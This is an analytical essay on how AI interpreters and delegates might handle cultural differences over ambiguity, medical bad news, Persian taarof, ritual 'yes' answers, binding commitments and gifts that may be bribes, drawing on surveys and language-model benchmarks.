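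European law leaves much of this decision to the designer. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the Commission's interpretation, which doesn't bind the courts. Automated translation tools don't have to announce that they are AI, but an AI agent that negotiates or manages correspondence must disclose that it is an AI agent and whom it acts for.

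A separate rule requires providers to mark AI-generated text. The European Commission exempts translations but not rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning beyond minor corrections. A translator that adapts manners seems to fall between the two. Even where the rule applies, the mark only has to be machine-readable, so the supervisor might never notice it.

The guidelines state that one prominent notice before the first exchange is enough in most cases for systems that must identify themselves as AI, and that people stop noticing repeated banners. The same approach suits cultural adaptation. Each party can learn at the start which kinds of wording the intermediary changes and where to find the close translation, and see another notice only when the intermediary does something the first notice didn't cover.

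### Ambiguity that protects people

In *AI as Relational Translator*, Yao Xiao and Rafael Calvo argue that more openness is not always better for the receiver, because an explanation can itself do harm. In high-context communication, people deliberately use indirectness and silence to protect face and keep a relationship intact. A system that spells everything out imposes a Western preference for explicitness and can leave people more exposed. Xiao and Calvo call this over-translation, and distinguish it from mis-translation, where the system infers the wrong meaning.

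The proposed remedy is to make explanations optional, present them as guesses, ask users to confirm them, and accept that someone may want to stay ambiguous. If a user says "I'm fine" in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, for example, the system would check with them rather than assume that nothing is wrong or rely on a cultural rule. The proposal comes from a position paper with a conceptual design, so there are no results yet.

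Suppose a restaurant owner in Bangkok has worked for years with a designer in Osaka through a chat translator. She asks him to become her business partner, and he replies, "What a wonderful idea. Let me think about it for a while." Both understand this as a no and prefer not to discuss it further. He has not openly rejected her, so they can carry on with the new menu.

If the intermediary rewrites his answer as a clear refusal, it destroys what they were protecting. A note telling her "This may be a polite refusal" does nearly as much damage as "This is a polite refusal", because both put the refusal on her screen. Presenting the explanation as a guess protects against mis-translation but hardly against over-translation. Asking him to confirm the guess would press him to refuse openly, as with the late report in Tokyo. Of Xiao and Calvo's suggestions, only making the explanation optional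 helps here.

The "explain" button has to appear beside every message. If it appears only beside messages that seem to have a hidden meaning, she can tell that a message may have one before she presses the button. The note it opens should describe the phrase without mentioning the designer: "People use this phrase both to ask for time and to decline." He should know from the start that such notes exist, just as he knows that she could look the phrase up in a book.

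Suppose she doesn't recognise the refusal and writes back, "Great, my lawyer will draft the contract this week." An optional note won't help her, because she doesn't see anything that needs explaining. The ambiguity still protects him, but it will soon cost her a lawyer's fee. Her reply is the first good evidence that they understood his message differently, so the intermediary should speak up now if its role allows it. It can tell both of them, "You may have different ideas about whether you have reached a decision." He can then say that this is a bad year for him to take on a partnership, and she can cancel the lawyer.

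## When one party expects to be told and the other expects silence

The restaurant owner in Bangkok and the designer in Osaka both preferred to leave his refusal unspoken. Silence is harder to handle when only one side wants it. The daughter who doesn't want the hospital to tell her father about his cancer is an example. Suppose now that the cancer is terminal. She and his doctor follow different disclosure norms, or rules about who should be told what.

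### The five parts of a disclosure norm

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, which she proposed in 2004, helps to compare such rules. It holds that information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of the setting it belongs to. *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!* (Warin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may pass from sender to recipient).

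Whether people think information should be shared can depend on who asks for it. In a test case from *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic illness and has Jordan's permission to share this. The person asking may be a medical specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. Although the illness and the permission stay the same, most people would be much happier for the coworker to tell the specialist than the journalist.

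Privacy research mostly asks which flows a norm forbids. But a norm can also require a flow, so keeping quiet can be a breach too. In the father's case, the two norms look like this:

| | The doctor's norm | The daughter's norm |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The doctor | The doctor |
| Recipient | The father | The daughter |
| Subject | The father | The father |
| Type of information | Diagnosis and prognosis (the likely course of the illness) | Diagnosis and prognosis |
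| Condition | He hears it first, and others only if he agrees | The family hears it first and decides how much to pass on |

The two norms agree on three of the five parts, but no flow of information satisfies both. If the doctor tells the father, she breaks the daughter's norm, and if she tells only the daughter, she breaks her own. The condition in the last row could resolve the conflict, because the doctor's norm allows the daughter to hear the news if the father agrees.

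Doctors differ in the same way. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) cites a study of 109 physicians who had to give a leukaemia diagnosis. Those in the United States were more likely to state it directly, while those in India, Argentina and Brazil more often gave the news in steps or told a family member first.

### Who wants patients to know

In the best-known survey, *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They asked about an imaginary patient with incurable cancer that had spread.

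| Share who agreed | European American | African American | Mexican American | Korean American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor should tell the patient the diagnosis | 87% | 88% | 65% | 47% |
| The doctor should tell the patient that he or she will probably die | 69% | 63% | 48% | 35% |
| The patient should make the decision about life support | 65% | 60% | 41% | 28% |

At least 90% of every group wanted the family to know, so the groups disagreed only about whether to tell the patient. Ethnicity predicted the answers better than income, schooling or religion did. But only 47% of Korean Americans favoured telling the patient the diagnosis, so an intermediary that guessed a Korean American's view from ethnicity would be right only about half the time. Among Korean Americans aged 81 or over, 25% favoured telling the patient, compared with 52% of younger ones. Among Mexican Americans, 83%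 of those who used more English and had more English-speaking friends favoured it, compared with 60% of the rest.

These norms also change. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90% of US doctors followed the daughter's norm and did not tell patients that they had cancer. When researchers repeated the survey in 1979, 97% of doctors had a policy of telling patients.

*Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* (Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues, 2026), a newer survey, found an even wider gap between support for disclosing a diagnosis and support for disclosing a poor prognosis. It questioned 737 people in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, between 2019 and 2021. In the group labelled as patients, 84% wanted patients to hear the diagnosis, but only 36% wanted them to hear a poor prognosis. Among clinicians, the figures were 99% and 7%. So the doctor may be the one who prefers silence. An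 interpreter in Jeddah might well meet a patient who asks how long she has to live and a doctor who avoids answering.

In the same group, 43% agreed that a doctor should withhold information if a relative asks, and 51% disagreed. Only 11% of clinicians agreed. The totals suggest that the 43% comes from a group of about 84 patients and about 118 relatives. The group includes 74 men, who can't have had the cancers in question. The paper therefore doesn't show how many patients would accept a relative's request for silence.

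Elsewhere, many people who want openness don't get it. In the Iranian study *Communication with cancer patients*, most respondents said that patients have a right to know and that they would want to know if they fell ill themselves. Yet caregivers reported that nobody had ever talked to 81 of 127 patients about their cancer. *Breaking bad news* (Tse, Chong and Fok, 2004) describes a similar gap in Hong Kong. Many families there object to telling the patient, and doctors often comply, although a population survey found that most people wanted the information. Families may be misjudging what their own relatives want.

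### What interpreters have done with bad news

Human interpreters have handled such requests in different ways. *Inuit interpreters engaged in end-of-life care in Nunavik, Northern Quebec* (Hordyk, Macdonald and Brassard, 2017) reports on meetings with 24 current and former interpreters, most of them untrained. Some translated a terminal prognosis exactly, because they thought the doctor expected it. This was more common in hospitals than in villages, where the interpreter often knew the patient. Others told patients that only God knew when someone would die. One interpreter, whose patient was also a friend, used gestures and vague phrases to convey how serious the cancer was.

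The reactions seemed to favour vagueness. One interpreter said many people came back to thank her for not telling them they had cancer, since they "had a rough idea" anyway. Another translated a doctor's blunt forecast, and people demanded to know why she had told the man he was dying. But gratitude is weak evidence here, because a patient who wanted the truth and never got it might not have known there was anything to complain about.

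Part of the trouble in Nunavik was who delivered the news. By custom, community leaders and elders bring news of a death, and several interpreters felt they were breaking this custom when medical staff gave them the task. In Jeddah, most respondents wanted to hear bad news face to face, and the head of the medical team was the most popular choice to deliver it. A voice from a tablet is probably the wrong way to deliver such news in both places. The hospital can reduce this problem by having the doctor, or an elder the patient chooses, sit with him and speak directly, so that the machine only translates.

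Trained interpreters soften news as well. *Interpreting in healthcare* (Bhalla, Iltis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 112 publications, quotes an interpreter about a doctor who walked in and announced a huge kidney tumour that he could do nothing about: "I could not do that." According to another review, *The emotional effects on professional interpreters of interpreting palliative care conversations*, health workers in Australia disagreed about whether interpreters may modify a message even when the provider knows. Telling the provider matters because a doctor who knows about a change can still correct it.

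An AI interpreter may soften bad news unasked. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, warns that machine translation can make urgent advice sound optional and cautious advice sound definite, with no sign of an error. This is a viewpoint article and doesn't measure how often such errors happen. Still, "you may have a few months" and "you have a few months" are different prognoses, so the doctor should ask the patient to say in his own words what he has understood.

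### The daughter's request

Suppose the father speaks only Korean, and the hospital supplies an AI interpreter on a tablet. While he is getting dressed after an examination and the doctor is out of the room, his daughter tells the tablet in Korean, "When the doctor says it's terminal, please leave that out." The table shows what could happen next.

| Action | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret everything without comment | The father hears what a patient who shared the doctor's language would hear | He may have preferred to leave the news to his daughter, and nobody can take it back |
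| Omit the prognosis | It follows the family's norm and spares him a shock | The doctor wrongly believes that he knows, and he makes decisions without the main fact |
| Soften it | He can take in the news more slowly | If the fact survives, the daughter's request fails; if it doesn't, this is an omission that is harder to detect |
| Pause and alert the doctor | Someone accountable can decide what to do | It takes time, and the father may guess the reason |
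| Have the doctor ask him how much he wants to know | He is the person whose wishes count most | The question hints at bad news, and he may answer to please his daughter |

Omission is the worst of these because it misleads both the father and the doctor. If the doctor next offers a treatment that might add a few weeks of life but would cause constant nausea, the father will weigh the nausea against a cure that nobody has promised, and the doctor will take his answer as informed consent. If the doctor herself decides to hold something back, someone accountable for the decision has made it and can reverse it, and the interpreter has nothing to leave out.

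An interpreter may soften the news only as far as the doctor does. Most of the people surveyed in Jeddah wanted the news to begin with "Allah's will" and a short introduction to the disease. An interpreter could tell the doctor beforehand that some patients prefer a gradual start, but it shouldn't add religious phrases the doctor didn't say or turn "we cannot cure this" into "this is serious".

The remaining option is to alert the doctor, and human interpreters have a written standard for doing so. The California Healthcare Interpreting Association tells interpreters to recognise that patient autonomy, including informed consent, may conflict with the world view of patients and their families, and then to alert the provider or someone else, such as a nurse, social worker or patient advocate. *Notes for Consecutive Interpreting*, an interpreting agency's handout, reproduces the standard, which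 gives the interpreter no authority to settle the conflict.

An alert of this kind is an exception to the rule that an intermediary speaking for itself gives both parties the same message. If the tablet told the father, "Your daughter has asked me not to say that you are dying," it would disclose the information in dispute. CHIA allows interpreters, in extreme circumstances, to interrupt and talk privately with the provider or the patient, and mentions sensitive matters that come up when several relatives are present. The interpreter should therefore explain in its opening notice that it may sometimes need to speak to one person alone.

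Software can do this discreetly. It should first tell the daughter that it can't leave anything out and that it will pass her request to the doctor, so that she has the chance to raise it herself. Then it can put a message on the doctor's own screen before the consultation resumes: "The patient's daughter has asked me to leave out any statement that his illness is terminal. I have told her that I can't. You may want to ask him how much he wishes to know."

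The message reports what the daughter said without generalising about Korean families. Her reason may have nothing to do with being Korean. Nortjé's *The Influence of Trauma on End-of-Life Decision-Making* describes a family that asked for silence because they feared that bad news would re-traumatise the patient. A doctor who attributed that request to culture would have missed what she most needed to discuss.

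The interpreter can delay a sentence long enough for the doctor to see the alert, but it cannot withhold it. If she reads the alert and decides to tell the father anyway, the interpreter translates everything she says.

### A right to know, or a right to choose

Some argue, partly on practical grounds, that patients of every culture have a right to know. Blackhall and colleagues concede that seriously ill people probably can't be deceived completely, since they can feel themselves getting worse, and that openness lets them express their feelings, receive comfort and choose among treatments. Families often invoke Chinese tradition, but Tse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from within it, arguing that Chinese views on autonomy and avoiding harm do not justify nondisclosure.

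*Is It Worth Knowing That You Might Die Tomorrow?* reports a 2017 argument by Stahl and Tomlinson that a doctor who respects a patient's own wish not to discuss the prognosis neither respects the patient's autonomy nor does the patient good. The paper itself defends disclosure on Kantian grounds, but describes these arguments as less convincing when the patient is about to die.

The other view is that a patient may leave the matter to the family. Blackhall and colleagues recommend asking patients whether they want to hear about their illness and make the decisions, or would rather have their family handle it. They cite Benjamin Freedman's 1993 paper on "offering truth" to uninformed cancer patients. They argue that forcing information on someone whose deepest values oppose it may be another version of "doctor knows best".

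The second view is more convincing. A father who says "talk to my daughter" has made a decision about his own life, and overruling him is hard to justify as respect for his autonomy. But Stahl and Tomlinson have a point if he doesn't realise what he is giving up, such as the chance to travel home while he still can. The doctor can mention that some decisions depend on the answer without revealing it.

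Under both views, neither a relative nor the interpreter may decide for a father who can choose for himself but has not been asked.

When a doctor asks patients how much they want to know about their results, the timing affects what they can infer from being asked. Imagine that 10 of every 100 people who have a certain scan turn out to have cancer. If the doctor asks all 100 before the scan, the question reveals nothing. If she waits for the results and asks the 10 with cancer but only 9 of the other 90, anyone she asks has a 10 in 19 chance of having cancer, about 53%. A hospital should therefore make the question routine, and the interpreting system can remind staff when a patient's record contains no answer.

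The question should also distinguish between the kinds of information a patient might want. Most of the Jeddah group wanted patients to know the diagnosis, most did not want them to hear a poor prognosis, and 81% wanted them involved in end-of-life discussions. Asking only "Do you want to know everything?" would have missed these differences. The doctor might say: "Some people want to hear all the details of their illness. Others want to know what it is but not what to expect, and some ask a relative to hear it for them. What would you prefer?"

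The father should answer without his daughter in the room, and certainly without her interpreting. In a case presented by the oncology site CancerNetwork, a family said that in their culture the patient's husband and his rabbi would decide what she should know. But when her family was out of the room, she repeatedly told a junior doctor that she wanted to know what was happening to her.

Even a well-timed private question can fail. A family that believes the decision belongs to them will think it wrong to ask the father at all. Some people also believe that talking about death brings it closer, as Stanford University's *Delivery of Care* notes of some Koreans, so they see even a hypothetical question as harmful. Asking before the scan makes this easier to bear but doesn't remove the objection. If the father says "my daughter handles these things", he may be speaking out of habit or courtesy,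 so the doctor should ask again at a later visit. If he is too confused to answer, the hospital has to follow its rules on who decides for him, and the interpreter should have no role in applying them.

### Remarks made aside

Sometimes the speaker is the one who wants silence. Bhalla and colleagues retell a story about a young doctor meeting an elderly Chinese-speaking man with a severely curved spine. The doctor jumped up and exclaimed, "Wow! This is the worst case I have ever seen." The interpreter introduced herself and asked the doctor how he wanted her to interpret that. Taken aback, he asked her to say that he was very happy to meet the patient, and she did.

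Her question was good because it returned the problem to the doctor, who had caused it. The result was less satisfactory, because the patient had seen his excitement and received a false explanation for it. An English-speaking patient would have heard the remark and could have objected. The doctor could have corrected himself honestly by saying, "I'm sorry, I got excited because I have rarely seen a spine like yours." An AI interpreter can give the speaker a chance to rephrase, but it shouldn't present the new sentence as a translation of the old one.

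Preventing such remarks is better. Like NCIHC, CHIA has interpreters warn people about this at the start, but people forget, and a microphone that is always on picks up murmurs that a human interpreter might miss. A light that shows when the device is listening, or a button that each person holds down to speak, would remind them every time. In business meetings, too, when four buyers discuss a price among themselves in their own language, they aren't addressing the seller, so an AI interpreter serving both sides should let each side switch it off.

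The interpreter should generally translate everything, but not an aside that reveals what a patient has asked not to hear. Suppose the father has told the doctor that he doesn't want to hear his prognosis, and she mutters to a nurse beside his bed, "He won't see Christmas." Translating this would override a choice he made for himself. The doctor should have spoken to the nurse out of his hearing, but since she didn't, the interpreter should withhold the remark, warn her on her screen and record what it did.

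### Questions about age, pay and religion

Two people can also disagree about whether a question is allowed. At a first meeting, a Korean manager asks a German engineer how old he is. Age helps Korean speakers choose the right forms of address, so the manager is asking in order to be polite. The engineer may find the question intrusive. In terms of contextual integrity, the sender, recipient, subject and type of information are the same for both men, but they differ over the condition for sharing it. The manager thinks people share their age so that they can address each other properly, while the engineer thinks they share it only if they want to.

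An interpreter should translate the question, because dropping it would leave the manager waiting for an answer. It can first tell the manager that some people find the question personal and offer to include his reason: "May I ask your age, so that I can address you properly?" The engineer can then give an age, or just say that first names are fine, which also tells the manager how to address the engineer.

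Purpose matters in the same way for questions about pay and religion. A nurse who asks about religion to plan for meals and prayer times can say so. The same question from an employer in a job interview is different because the answer could lead to the applicant's rejection. If the applicant refuses to answer, the interpreter should translate the refusal without making it sound evasive. Even if the system has the person's age, salary or faith in a profile, it should never supply the answer itself.

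### What models know about such norms

Warin and colleagues tested people and language models on similar judgments. They asked 944 people in Germany and Singapore what a smart speaker should say about their money, health, whereabouts or social life when a partner, friend, coworker or boss was listening. The situation predicted the answers better than the person's general attitudes did. People's willingness to disclose to friends depended on how close they were, but they held back with a boss regardless of closeness. People in Singapore were generally more willing to disclose than those in Germany.

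GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models judged the same scenarios, and their answers diverged from people's expectations, particularly where the cultures differed. In scenarios involving a polite lie, such as claiming another engagement to decline an invitation, people wanted the speaker to disclose less, and the Germans were especially strict. A delegate with access to its user's calendar should likewise not reveal that the user is free that evening.

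A hospital or company's choice of model may matter more than where its users come from. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested models on conflicts between a person's preference and a culture's expectations. They answered "allow" in 0.8% to 34.2% of cases, depending on the model, and the choice of model had a stronger statistical effect (0.354) than the country (0.121). The language of the prompt also matters. Eriksson and colleagues found that models underestimated how much everyday norms vary, but that asking about 16 societies in a local language reduced this error by 22% to 69%. The models were still poor at telling which societies were stricter, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43.

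Newer tests more closely resemble the father's consultation. *MuPPET* (2026) examines whether assistants can infer unstated privacy norms when many people share a conversation. *CCBENCH* (2026) uses health questions in which the user only hints at a cultural norm, such as a Māori patient's expectation of some personal connection before any medical talk. But a model could pass both tests and still fail to identify what this father wants.

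## When an offer, a gift or a yes binds in one culture only

When a taxi driver in Tehran says, "Be my guest this time," he usually still expects the fare, but a visitor may take the ride as a gift and believe they owe nothing.

### How taarof works

The driver's offer is an example of taarof, the Persian custom of ritual offers and refusals. Koutlaki (2002), in *Offers and expressions of thanks as face enhancing acts*, studied it in recordings of everyday conversations in Tehran and London. People refuse almost any offer at least once, and the person offering then has to insist. Iranians criticise someone who offers only once for making a "dry and empty" taarof. Some guests leave the table half-hungry because nobody pressed them hard enough to eat, and others can't convince a host that they are full.

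In one recording, a man takes a friend shopping in the Tehran bazaar, where he knows the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper refuses payment eight times, once swearing by God that he is speaking "without ceremony". Partway through, he names a discounted price, 1,500 tomans. When the friend pays, the shopkeeper pushes some of the money back, and the man who brought the friend eventually takes it. All three knew from the start that the shopkeeper would take payment. His refusals showed generosity and respect for them, and Koutlaki notes that he would have refused fewer times with strangers.

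The customers answered each refusal of payment with thanks, which meant "no, we will pay". In Brown and Levinson's theory, an offer threatens the hearer because it may put them in debt, and giving thanks humbles the speaker because it admits that debt. Koutlaki argues that among Iranians, offering and thanking raise the standing of both people.

Counting refusals is not a reliable way to find the real offer. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes a guest who turns down food twice and accepts the third offer, because the third is the real one. Software that applied this count to payments would have prompted the customers in the bazaar to keep their money after the third refusal, although five more refusals were to follow.

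Asking "Do you really mean it?" doesn't work either, because a person who has made a ritual invitation can't honestly answer yes or no, according to Isaacs and Clark (1990). *A Comparative Study of Ostensible Invitations in English and Persian* (Dastpak and Mollaei, 2011) applied their analysis to Persian. Some clues that help in English are also weaker in Persian. In the 2011 study, guests had prompted about 75% of the ritual invitations in English but only about 40% in Persian.

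Asking the price did work in the bazaar. The man who knew the shopkeeper began by asking what they owed, and after several refusals the shopkeeper named a price. When customers ask in a way that assumes they will pay, the shopkeeper can be generous and still earn a living.

### The taxi fare in three translations

Suppose the taxi passenger speaks only English and is using a translation app. The app could translate the driver's offer in three ways.

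| Translation | What the passenger hears | What she probably does | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | "Be my guest this time." | Thanks him and gets out | The driver loses the fare, and she looks like a cheat |
| Adapted | "The fare is 300,000 tomans, please." | Pays | The driver seems curt, and if he meant the offer, she pays for a gift |
| Explained | "Be my guest this time", with a note that drivers often say this as a courtesy and still expect the fare | Offers to pay, and insists if he refuses | Neither loses much, though a driver who meant it has to refuse again |

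A literal translation can fail in both directions. If the app turns her "Thank you, that's very kind" into a standard Persian phrase of thanks, the driver may take it as a polite refusal of the free ride, as the shopkeeper did, and still expect payment as she leaves.

The adapted version gets the driver paid, but it replaces his offer with a demand. Koutlaki's shopkeeper kept refusing the money partly because taking it too readily would have made him look hardened by profit, and the app would make the driver look that way. The app would also have to know the fare to produce this version.

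The explained version is the best of the three. An interpreter should usually leave cultural explanations to the people concerned, but this driver can't explain that his offer is a courtesy without spoiling it. So the note should describe the phrase and leave the decision to the passenger. If he keeps refusing, she can hold out the money, as the customers in the bazaar did, and a driver who really wants to treat her will give it back.

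The same misunderstanding can also hurt an Iranian visitor to Hamburg, who may go hungry after politely declining lunch because her host takes the first refusal as final.

### How well models handle taarof

In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) built TaarofBench, the first test of taarof for language models. It has 450 role-play scenarios on 12 topics, such as gifts, payment and compliments. The researchers wrote the original scenarios from academic and cultural references, had GPT-4 produce variations, and asked five native speakers to review them all. Persian custom calls for taarof in about 70% of the original scenarios. In the rest it would be out of place, for example when an instructor needs a student to taste a new recipe.

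The model plays one of the people and gives a single reply, which GPT-4 marks right or wrong by comparing it with a written description of the expected behavior. On 50 replies that the researchers also marked by hand, GPT-4's marks matched theirs 94% of the time. The five models, all from 2024, are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. Three groups of 11 people answered 30 of the scenarios.

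| Share of replies that met the expectation | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers, with Persian family backgrounds | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

The models did about as well as foreigners. Their high scores in the last column are weak evidence that they understand taarof, because a model with no knowledge of the custom would also reply directly. Even native speakers missed the expected behavior almost one time in five, so an intermediary shouldn't treat the custom as a fixed rule.

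Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score on the taarof scenarios from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's by 33.1 points, while the two Llama-based models gained 11 to 13 points. An intermediary should therefore probably give its model the driver's own Persian words, not just an English translation.

Examples and training also helped. Putting 12 worked examples in the prompt raised Llama 3's score from 37.2% to 57.6%. Training it to imitate good replies raised its score to 59.0% on scenarios it hadn't seen. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, raised it to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score. Neither kind of training made it overdo taarof, since its score also rose on scenarios that didn't call for taarof, though the test set had only 27 of these.

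Some correct answers came with wrong reasons. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o insisted on paying, as taarof requires, but its explanation was that the man customarily covers the meal. Taarof requires the same insistence from anyone in that situation. An app that gave this explanation would handle the dinner correctly but teach its user a false rule.

TaarofBench mostly measures whether a model can take part in taarof. Only about a quarter of its scenarios test whether the model can recognize taarof in what someone else says, which an interpreter has to do. Sakhaeirad and colleagues came closer to testing this skill when they asked seven small models whether behavior was appropriate in Iran. Gemma 3 12B accepted 92% of the appropriate behavior but rejected only 31% of the violations. Such a model is of little use for warning a passenger that she is about to do something wrong.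 Extra training on Persian text seemed to make detecting violations harder. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73% of them, while its Persian-trained version, Dorna2, rejected 30%.

It is unclear how well the leading models of late 2026 would handle taarof. In their October 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues still use the 2025 results to describe how "frontier models" handle it.

### A yes that means "I hear you"

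Japanese listeners often say *hai* to show that they are following. Japan Intercultural Consulting, a training company, compares this to the English "uh-huh", but notes that Japanese speakers translate it as "yes". A seller who reads out five terms and hears "yes" after each one may think the buyer has accepted all five. An interpreter can prevent this just by translating accurately, using "uh-huh" or "I see" when that is what the listener means by *hai*.

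Persian has grander formulas that are riskier for a delegate. *How Ta’ārof works* (Ghaderi, 2025) lists "Whatever you command" as a polite way to express willingness, and "The authority is with you" as a way to leave a choice to someone else. A delegate looking for signs of acceptance might record either phrase as consent to its latest price.

The most famous story about such a misunderstanding is wrong. For decades, people said that when President Nixon pressed Prime Minister Sato to limit Japanese textile exports in 1969, Sato answered *zensho shimasu*, a vague phrase that the interpreter translated as "I will do my best", and Nixon took it as a promise. In *New Perspective on a Legend of Prime Minister Sato's Remark to President Nixon*, Hinoki (2016) examined the declassified Japanese and English records and found that Sato never used the phrase, although other remarks of his may have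 sounded like a promise. Nixon did feel let down. In a 1971 letter, described in The Japan Times article *Nixon blamed Prime Minister Sato for textile talks breakdown in '71* (2014), he wrote that after another meeting in October 1970 he had thought the two countries were going to reach an agreement.

People also say yes to get through an uncomfortable conversation. The linguist Diana Eades found that many speakers of Aboriginal English answer "yes" to show that they are obliging, whether or not they agree or even understand. Australian lawyers call this gratuitous concurrence. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commission Submission on Common Difficulties Facing Aboriginal Witnesses* (2012) recommends that courts limit leading questions, avoid either/or questions, and clarify doubtful answers with open questions. In one trial, lawyers asked witnesses either/or questions such as "Did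 you go out or did you stay at home?" and often got the answer "yes".

Even a signature may not show consent. *Legal update no. 296* (Australian Government Solicitor, 2021) reports that in May 2021 the Federal Court of Australia ordered the phone company Telstra to pay a penalty of A$50 million. According to the consumer regulator, the ACCC, sales staff had signed up 108 Indigenous customers for phone contracts that they did not understand and could not afford. The staff exploited these customers rather than simply misunderstanding them, but an AI sales agent that treats every yes as consent could do similar harm without anyone intending it.

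### Favours and contracts

Koutlaki describes Iranian society as a set of overlapping networks. A person can ask a relative to help a colleague, and then owes the relative a favour. Iranians call this obligation *mennat*, and Koutlaki says they experience it more as an ordinary part of life than as a burden.

Suppose a German exporter needs storage space in Dubai over a holiday, and its Iranian partner there offers to ask a cousin. The exporter's delegate replies, "Yes, please do." The exporter sends a warm thank-you note and considers the matter closed. The partner now owes the cousin, and may hope that the exporter will find the cousin's daughter an internship one day. The delegate has accepted something the exporter never agreed to. Before replying, it should have told the exporter that this would be a personal favour, that the partner might expect help in return, and that renting space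 was also possible.

A contract can also bind the parties to different things. Business advice often contrasts cultures where signing ends the negotiation with cultures where it begins a relationship in which each side is expected to help when the other runs into trouble. Suppose a supplier signs a one-year contract at a fixed price, and the cost of steel rises by 30%. The supplier writes, "We hope for your understanding in this difficult time", expecting to discuss the price. The buyer reads this as notice that the supplier intends to break the contract.

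The intermediary shouldn't guess the supplier's view from its nationality. German and Chinese law both let a party seek changes to a contract after a fundamental and unforeseen change in circumstances, while English law rarely does, so even the law doesn't divide neatly into East and West. It is better to ask both sides before they sign, "What should happen if the cost of steel rises by more than 10%?" If their answers differ, they can settle the disagreement while it is still easy to resolve and write the agreed answer into the contract.

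### Confirming a commitment before it binds

An interpreter does not commit anyone to an agreement, but a delegate may be able to. In many legal systems, an agent that appears to have authority can bind its principal even if it breaks its private instructions. Companies can also be liable for what their software tells people. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds. A delegate therefore needs a procedure for making commitments that the other side knows about from the start.

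1. Before the talks, the delegate tells the other party what it can agree to alone and who must approve the rest. For example: "I can discuss prices, but no agreement is final until Ms Weber and Mr Karimi have both confirmed it."

2. During the talks, it separates courtesy from commitment. It can ask of each statement who would do what, by when and for how much. "Whatever you command" answers none of these. "Fifteen hundred tomans" answers the last, and the setting supplies the others. The delegate translates and returns courtesies, but doesn't enter them in the record of what the parties have agreed.

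3. It then restates every commitment in plain terms, in both languages: "Mr Karimi's company will deliver 400 units to Hamburg by 3 March. Ms Weber's company will pay 12,000 euros within 30 days of delivery. Neither side owes the other anything else." The last sentence gives anyone who is counting on a favour or a later price review a reason to speak up.

4. Each principal confirms separately, so that nobody has to back out in front of the other. The delegate asks, "What will you deliver, and by what date?" because "Do you agree?" invites a courteous yes. If the two accounts differ, nothing is binding yet.

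Neither silence nor the absence of a clear no counts as confirmation. Software can easily miss an indirect refusal. In tests of how AI models refuse harmful requests, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that refusals in Persian (Farsi) often began with an explanation or offered an alternative, without explicitly refusing. The model judging the answers missed refusals unless they came at the beginning.

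Some people will find the procedure insulting. Someone who has just said "We are like brothers" may take a numbered list of obligations as an accusation. The delegate can reduce the offence by announcing the procedure beforehand, using it for every deal, and waiting until the courtesies are over to produce the list. For small sums, such as a taxi fare, it can skip the list and the signatures.

A confirmation can also be a courtesy, especially from someone junior who doesn't want to embarrass a superior. For large commitments, the delegate should look for a step with financial consequences, such as a deposit or a purchase order, just as payment settled the sale in the bazaar.

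### When one side's gift is the other side's bribe

A medical supplier in Shanghai is bidding for a contract with a public hospital in Germany. At the Mid-Autumn Festival, it sends the hospital's purchasing manager a box of mooncakes and a 900-euro watch. The supplier may see the gifts as a normal way to honour a business relationship, and a refusal as a rejection of that relationship. The hospital's lawyers will see a bidder giving an expensive present to the official who is choosing among the bids.

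If the manager's AI delegate handles her mail, it must not accept the watch or write a thank-you letter that implies she has accepted it. It should tell her and whoever enforces the hospital's gift rules. The reply to the supplier can decline the watch without accusing anyone: "Thank you for your kind wishes for the festival. The hospital's rules do not allow staff to accept gifts from bidders, so we are returning the watch." Citing a rule that applies to every bidder causes the supplier less loss of face than mentioning bribery would. If the rules allow it, the department can share the mooncakes.

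A delegate can adapt a greeting to local custom because the greeting concerns only the people who exchange it. A gift to an official also affects other bidders, patients and taxpayers, and the two parties can't consent on their behalf. The principal may also face prosecution. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, courts must disregard local custom unless the written law of the official's country permits or requires the gift.

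The delegate should also be cautious because it usually can't verify the custom. An official who wants a bribe has an incentive to call it a tradition, and a delegate that gave in to such claims would soon receive more. Company rules may be stricter than the law, and the delegate has to follow those too, because its principal has decided how much risk to accept.

Critics can fairly reply that these limits are themselves cultural. A rule that bans all presents but allows expensive lunches may simply reflect the habits of the people who wrote it. British companies may take clients to a rugby match if the hospitality is reasonable, but a cash gift in a red envelope, customary at a Chinese wedding, could alarm their lawyers. Rich countries' laws also differ. US law on foreign bribery exempts payments that merely speed up routine official work, while British law has no such exemption.

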